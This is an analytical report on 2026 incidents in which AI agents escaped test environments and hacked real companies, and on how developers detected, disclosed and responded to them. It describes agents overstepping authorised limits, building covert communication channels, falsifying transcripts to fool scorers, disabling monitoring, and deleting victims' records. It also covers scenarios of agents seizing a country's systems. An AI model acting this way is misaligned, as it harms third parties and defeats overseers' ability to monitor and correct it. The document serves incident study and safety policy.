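OpenAI had signs of trouble almost two months before it understood them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents crashed the internal service they were using to communicate. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. By 8 July the agents had built another one. Axios' *OpenAI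 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. As at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, the people who had seen the problem weren't deciding what to do about it.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026) and announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI responded by asking whether it had been affected, not knowing that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same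 incident.

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted it to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and had identified three incidents by the end of the second. It published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

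The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. All three took place during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, as in ExploitGym. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
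- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library used by programmers. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

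By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic hadn't noticed either, although it had the transcripts all along. The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. An employee who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of coming across any of the six. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to check all the runs and an idea of what to look for.

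The search still missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's staff found it in August, when they were collecting transcripts for METR and discovered another set of tests that had been connected to the internet. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

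A developer that searches once and finds nothing may have missed an incident. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened, and only because outsiders were about to examine its records.

### How Meta and Google found out

It is less clear that OpenAI's disclosure led Meta or Google to search for anything.

| Developer | When the break-ins happened | When and how the developer found out | When the public found out |
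|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 20 July, from its own alert and a conversation with the victim | 21 July |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | April or later | 23–24 July, from its own search | 30 July |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | August, while collecting transcripts for METR | September |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 or 6 August |
| Google | May | End of July, apparently from its testing contractor | 18 September |

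A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August. But Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident after the news site The Information broke the story on 6 August, so it is unclear whether Meta came forward unprompted. Mann's report for The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had changed the victim's internal systems.

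In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. In the same statement, Meta compared the incident to those already reported at other companies but didn't explain how it found out. Meta wouldn't tell NPR (2026) anything more about what its model had done.

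Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Google said that Gemini had mistaken the companies' websites for part of the test, according to *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly took no information from them.

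Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July but didn't think it had to make them public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that all the relevant developers had received notice in late July.

Google therefore seems to have learned of its failures from a supplier rather than from its own search. Most likely, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search, Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular checked its other customers' tests and told Google. Meta may well have found out in the same way, but it has not publicly confirmed this. Anthropic's public appeal to other developers probably made little difference to Google, which heard about its own cases at around the same time.

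Of the four developers, only Anthropic has said how many test runs it searched. OpenAI also reviewed its past records and disclosed six more incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Meta and Google have described specific incidents, but neither has published the results of a wider search.

It is unclear whether other developers, such as xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, searched. Their silence doesn't show that their models behaved well. A silent developer may never have searched, may have searched and found nothing, or may have found something and not disclosed it. For seven weeks, an outsider couldn't have told which of these was true of Google.

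### A failure shared through a supplier

Irregular built the test environments involved in all four of Anthropic's incidents and in Meta's and Google's. Irregular told NPR that Meta's incident was the same kind as Anthropic's, and later told Sabin that the same security problems had led to Google's. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

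Three competitors that train their own models thus depended on the same safeguard, and it failed for all of them. To discover this shared dependence, a developer would have had to ask which contractors its competitors used. Researchers measure how similar models are by comparing their answers to test questions, but that comparison would not have revealed the dependence.

Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, its others between April and July, and Google's in May. Developers therefore had months to learn from the early cases, but nobody knew about them. In the formula for a race between learning and global loss, v is the chance that a loss is local and visible to other developers. These break-ins contributed nothing to v until someone looked for them.

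Once Anthropic found the problem, sharing a supplier became an advantage for the developers. Irregular knew which customers had used the faulty environments and could warn them directly, even if they would never have searched on their own. It could also correct the fault for all of them at once.

But a contractor's mistake explains only how the models reached the internet, not what they did there. The Hugging Face attack began on OpenAI's own systems, where the agents broke through controls meant to keep them offline. In an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, there was no configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, during which the model took a series of unauthorised actions. So even a developer that had never hired Irregular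 had good reason to check its own models.

### Anthropic's second account of the cause

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its test. On this view, Claude attacked real companies because it had been misinformed, and it was arguably reasonable to think they were part of a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, though it warned against concluding much from three cases.

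In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

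The new account rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model from some point in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the events that had led up to it, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

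When Anthropic restarted the research model from points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to influence. It had accepted that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack, and hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue. Anthropic's July report didn't mention that Opus 4.7 had also deleted some of the victim's records in the original incident.

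Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden their actions or pursued aims of their own. It regards the incidents as severe cases of faults it already knew about, not as a new kind of misalignment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the test doesn't establish how they would behave towards a real company. These findings are Anthropic's assessment of its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

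The change matters to other developers because someone who accepted the first account would check that test environments were offline, while someone who accepted the second would also test whether their own models ignore signs that a target is real. Anthropic revised its account in about six weeks, whereas nuclear experts took six years to correct theirs of Chernobyl. But Anthropic had issued its appeal to other developers with the first version. When Google confirmed its own cases in September, its security chief mentioned changes that the contractor had made to its testing processes.

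Other developers' searches might also miss the worst cases. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that the internet was simulated.

### If OpenAI had not reported

The attack on Hugging Face would have become public without OpenAI's announcement, since Hugging Face announced it first. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were responsible, and this seems to have made a large difference. Anthropic didn't start its review in the five days after Hugging Face's announcement, but started it two days after OpenAI's. Five days is a short time, so Anthropic might have acted later even if OpenAI had announced nothing. Still, even OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents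 from what Hugging Face had published.

If OpenAI had not wanted to report, it would have had trouble keeping the secret. By 20 July it had contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials, so Hugging Face had a good chance of working out where they came from. Google kept quiet about its break-ins until journalists heard of them.

OpenAI being unable to report the attack would have been a more serious obstacle. By 19 July its agents controlled part of its research computers, and some had practised falsifying their transcripts to deceive a scorer. If they had been hiding from OpenAI's staff instead, as Cotra fears later agents might, the company might not have traced the attack to them. Other developers would then have heard only that unidentified agents had broken into a popular platform, and would have had little idea what to look for in their own records.

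Without OpenAI's example, Anthropic's break-ins could have stayed hidden for much longer. The victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and although the software library's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, this didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. The AI Security Institute's incident might have prompted a search, as it involved one of the same models, but it is unclear whether the institute would still have published its report. Anthropic would probably have searched later, if at all, and Irregular would have had no reason to warn Google in July.

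OpenAI could report so much because the failure left it almost intact. It still had most of the transcripts, and nine of its researchers were available to answer the investigators' questions. The banks Kim and Miner studied seem to have learned more from competitors that nearly failed than from those that failed, perhaps for the same reason. If a developer had lost its records and staff along with its business, others could have been left with little more than Hugging Face's account.

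## What changed after the 2026 break-ins, compared with what was predicted

People who study AI risk have long disagreed about whether a limited disaster would make developers and governments more careful. The 2026 break-ins gave them a case to check their predictions against. The damage was small, the public learned who was responsible, and everyone who might have responded could still do so.

### What people expected from a warning shot

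A 2026 essay on warning shots, the one that contrasts Colonial Pipeline with the Ukrainian power cut, gives eight conditions for such an event to lead to effective action:

- Likely: the event is plausible enough to expect at all.
- Timely: it comes while people can still prevent something worse.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: the harm arrives before people can get used to it.
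- Unexpected: it surprises the people whose minds need to change.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it.
- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development.
- Response ready: a workable policy already exists and has well-placed supporters.

The essay grades several possible disasters on the first seven. A pandemic created with AI would be visceral, but investigators might never establish AI's part in it. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure would be easier to blame on AI, but people might respond by demanding more AI for defence. The essay concludes that a warning shot that produces an appropriate response may well never come, so nobody should wait for one. It leaves AI systems that escape human control for later work, so it makes no specific prediction about an event like the Hugging Face attack.

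The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written in 2025, is more pessimistic about developers. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. The supplement instead compares AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was poisoning them. It predicts that developers will retrain a misbehaving model until the misbehaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. It also predicts that the public will lose interest, because each escape attempt will be only a little more competent than the last.

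The supplement also criticizes governments for not banning the riskiest research on viruses after COVID-19, which it considers an ideal occasion for a ban, whether or not a laboratory leak caused the pandemic. It accepts that a disaster can lead to drastic action if officials already want to take it. Its example is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with which Iraq had little to do.

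People who expect warning shots to help usually imagine a developer catching a model defeating the company's security and copying itself out. This would be evidence that the model was both highly capable and misaligned. Campaigners could also ask politicians and military officers beforehand what evidence would persuade them to act.

A study involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggests that some findings about AI capabilities may persuade sceptics more than actual harm. Sceptics in the study put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They expected to raise that estimate to 1% if evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage.

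### How OpenAI responded to its own failure

OpenAI stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

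Monitoring may be the most expensive change. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' reasoning for misbehaviour, but had not used it on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, which gives competitors a reason not to adopt it.

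OpenAI also looked for causes in training, contrary to the supplement's prediction. It found that cheating and unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. And 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's diagnosis is less certain than NASA's, because the company believes that the secret communication grew out of training in legitimate teamwork but hasn't demonstrated this. It now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and is teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

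OpenAI attributes these changes partly to the break-in and partly to early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have dangerous hacking abilities. It stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). TechSpot notes that the slowdown came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that didn't slow down. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face".

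In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave the test results, not the break-in, as its reason. But the trouble staying within authorised tasks resembles what the agents did in July, so OpenAI had probably not fixed that problem, though its tests now detected it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

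### What Anthropic learned from OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records and to fix a weakness that had not caused its own break-ins. Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic says that escape made clear that it should strengthen the environments themselves. It moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to better-isolated systems and used unreleased models to look for ways out.

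Anthropic also ran an experiment using the details OpenAI had published. It trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which the model could earn rewards by cheating, then put it into simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack and the UK AI Security Institute's incident. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated companies, while the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested did nothing as bad. Other developers therefore have a reason to look for environments that reward cheating in their own training. The evidence is limited because another AI model made up the results of every action.

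Anthropic's other August changes responded mainly to its own incidents. New software blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The company paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also asked outside testers to check that a task is solvable before giving it to a model, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, which would make the old wording false.

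Not everything Anthropic did in 2026 was a response to the break-ins. In April, before they were public, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In this work, Anthropic largely overlooked tests run by outside companies, where the incidents in the July report happened.

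In October, Anthropic reported further problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

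| Change | Whose failure it responded to | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic searches its past tests | OpenAI's | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic strengthens its test environments | OpenAI's and its own | Its own incidents and OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic sets rules for outside testers | Its own | The incidents happened in outside companies' environments |
| OpenAI pauses training and extends monitoring | Its own | The attack and Astra's capabilities |
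| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None named | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | Its own | Claude's actions on real websites |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | None | Better security and alignment |

### Outside assessors and the pace of development

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (Mills, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

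Outside assessment began before the break-ins. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities.

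The break-ins also increased discussion of whether developers should slow down together. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination on the speed of development. Anthropic itself wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had unilaterally delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities.

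The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The estimate comes from a model, but it is plausible that one company's delay has little effect, since competitors keep training and Anthropic continues its own smaller-scale research.

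### Lawsuits, investigations and federal politics

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of other incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

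According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). So even the developer that published the most about its failures may have disclosed at most about a third of them.

The earlier formula for a race between learning and global loss shows how much this could matter. Suppose each failure has a 1% chance of being global, and each local failure that outsiders see has a 10% chance of leading people to end the danger. The chance of a global loss before people end the danger is then about 23% if outsiders see 34% of failures, and about 9% if they see every local failure.

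The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, although a court could count violations differently. The state is also asking for a court order and any profits from the alleged violations, and these requests matter more. The lawsuit could encourage disclosure if developers conclude that they get sued for hiding incidents. It could also lead them to keep fewer written records.

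Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on a safety pact and said the attack "should serve as a warning shot to us all" (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

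In Washington, the attack led mostly to inquiries rather than new rules. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI of plans for a subcommittee investigation and sent the company 16 questions, and METR's president testified to the Senate on 30 September. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought Congress had only a remote chance of passing an AI safety law before the November election.

On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, President Donald Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", but on 4 October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". It isn't clear how much the break-ins influenced these statements or the creation of the task force.

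### Did the warning work?

The Hugging Face attack meets some of the eight conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened |
| Timely | Yes, so far | Developers could still change their models and safeguards |
| Visceral | Weakly | Nobody died and Hugging Face kept running |
| Sudden | Yes | The attack lasted about two and a half days |
| Unexpected | Partly | It surprised the public more than specialists |
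| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible |
| Backlash | Partly | It led to a lawsuit, but also to calls for more AI in defence |
| Response ready | Partly | Developers had monitoring tools, but Congress had no agreed policy |

Specialists had seen smaller cases before. A May report by METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The attack seems to have changed fewer minds than one might expect among people who hadn't been following such reports. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued soon afterwards that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications.

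People also disagreed about AI's responsibility. Bonta's complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames the company's decisions. The AI's behavior and the company's decisions can both be causes, but they suggest different remedies. A court can order a company to supervise its tests, but that won't change what its models are disposed to do when supervision fails.

The backlash partly matched what the warning-shots essay predicted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. These may be sensible precautions, but they give people reasons to build more capable AI.

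There is a good case that the warning worked. A failure that killed nobody led a competitor to find its own hidden break-ins within two days and to strengthen safeguards that hadn't yet failed. OpenAI paused training at considerable cost. Within four months, both companies had given outsiders much more access. By comparison, American utilities took nine months to set up INPO after Three Mile Island.

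The argument that little changed is based on the pace of development. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, and Amodei did not attribute Anthropic's longer delay to any incident. Both companies released new flagship models in November. The changes known in detail were also mostly made by two developers, and much less is known about what Google and Meta changed in their own practices.

On the evidence so far, the break-ins changed how developers test models much more than how fast they build them. That is roughly what one should expect when a failure exposes an obvious fault in testing. A developer can close an internet connection without falling behind its competitors, but it would fall behind if it slowed down for long. Four months is a short time to judge by, and better testing may still prevent a disaster, but the break-ins haven't produced the coordinated slowdown that some people hoped a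 warning shot would bring.

### If the failing firm could not report

Much of this learning depended on OpenAI's willingness to disclose details. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were still pressing the company for basic details three days after its announcement. OpenAI published the full technical report after another month, though the law would not have required it to.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. When the law does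 require a report, the developer sends it to the state, not to the public or other developers.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how far these duties cover a research model that a company never released. The duties also don't help if the developer hasn't noticed the failure or has lost the evidence.

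Some records of AI failures exist outside the company responsible. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, and METR keeps a catalogue of incidents based partly on confidential information from developers. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor compiled from news articles, so the monitor can't include anything journalists haven't found. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting systems based on public data leave out the most useful evidence, such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. Aviation's reporting systems, by comparison, collect detailed data on near-misses as well as accidents.

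Developers' internal records may not survive a worse failure. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. METR argued the same month that developers should protect their monitoring and logging tools as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems may start to cover up evidence. Developers could send copies of their logs to an outside organisation as the logs are made, over a connection that doesn't let agents change or delete the copies.

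Investigators also need to know why a model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a bad action alone doesn't prove misalignment, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has usually turned up a benign explanation. On 28 July METR proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious incidents. They would ask:

- which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards
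- how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they colluded or deceived people
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- which parts of training produced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would deal with that cause

To answer these questions, investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, a way to search the training data, and permission to run the models themselves. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to establish the basic facts more quickly.

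The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack was relatively narrow. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's consent and could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create an investigator with legal powers, like the National Transportation Safety Board. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no US agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate such an incident. Such an agency could compel a company's staff to testify and order the company to preserve its records without the company's consent, but it couldn't recover records that nobody had kept.

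### Three imagined losses

Suppose an AI agent manages a small clinic's records. After a confusing instruction, it deletes the patient files, the backups and the log of its own actions. The clinic never recovers the files, and its staff blame the company that supplied the backup system. Nobody is injured, so California's law doesn't require a report. The developer may still have a transcript, but has no reason to look at it, and thousands of other businesses keep using the same model. Nobody learns from the failure because nobody connects the damage with its cause. A separate copy of the agent's log would probably be enough to make the connection, if the clinic had somewhere to send it.

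Suppose that agents take over a developer's research computers, destroy its models and training records, and drive it into bankruptcy. Everyone knows that AI caused the loss, but nobody can rerun the models or check how the developer trained them. The company that must report what happened has hardly any staff, and former employees keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. Other developers, like the engineers who investigated Mars Observer, have a long list of possible causes and no way to choose between them.

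It would help here if outsiders held copies of the developer's transcripts and models, and if assessors could publish without the developer's permission. Storing copies of a dangerous model creates another target for thieves, so the storage would need to be at least as secure as the developer's own. Assessors would also have to agree beforehand on who may approve or redact their findings if the developer no longer exists.

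Finally, suppose a small country lets AI agents run its payments, ports and tax system. The agents lock officials out, and the officials can't shut them down without cutting off wages and food imports. The government never regains control. It would have received incident reports and ordered an investigation, and the agents now control its records. The government blames a foreign cyberattack in its last public statement, and neighbouring governments may believe that.

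Even a correct explanation might come too late for countries that use the same models. The United States was separated from Europe by an ocean and had more than a year to respond to the fall of France, whereas these countries might have days. An international duty to notify other countries, like the one for nuclear accidents, would help only if the warning went out before the agents cut communications. Other governments would also need to have decided beforehand which systems to disconnect and practised running them by hand.
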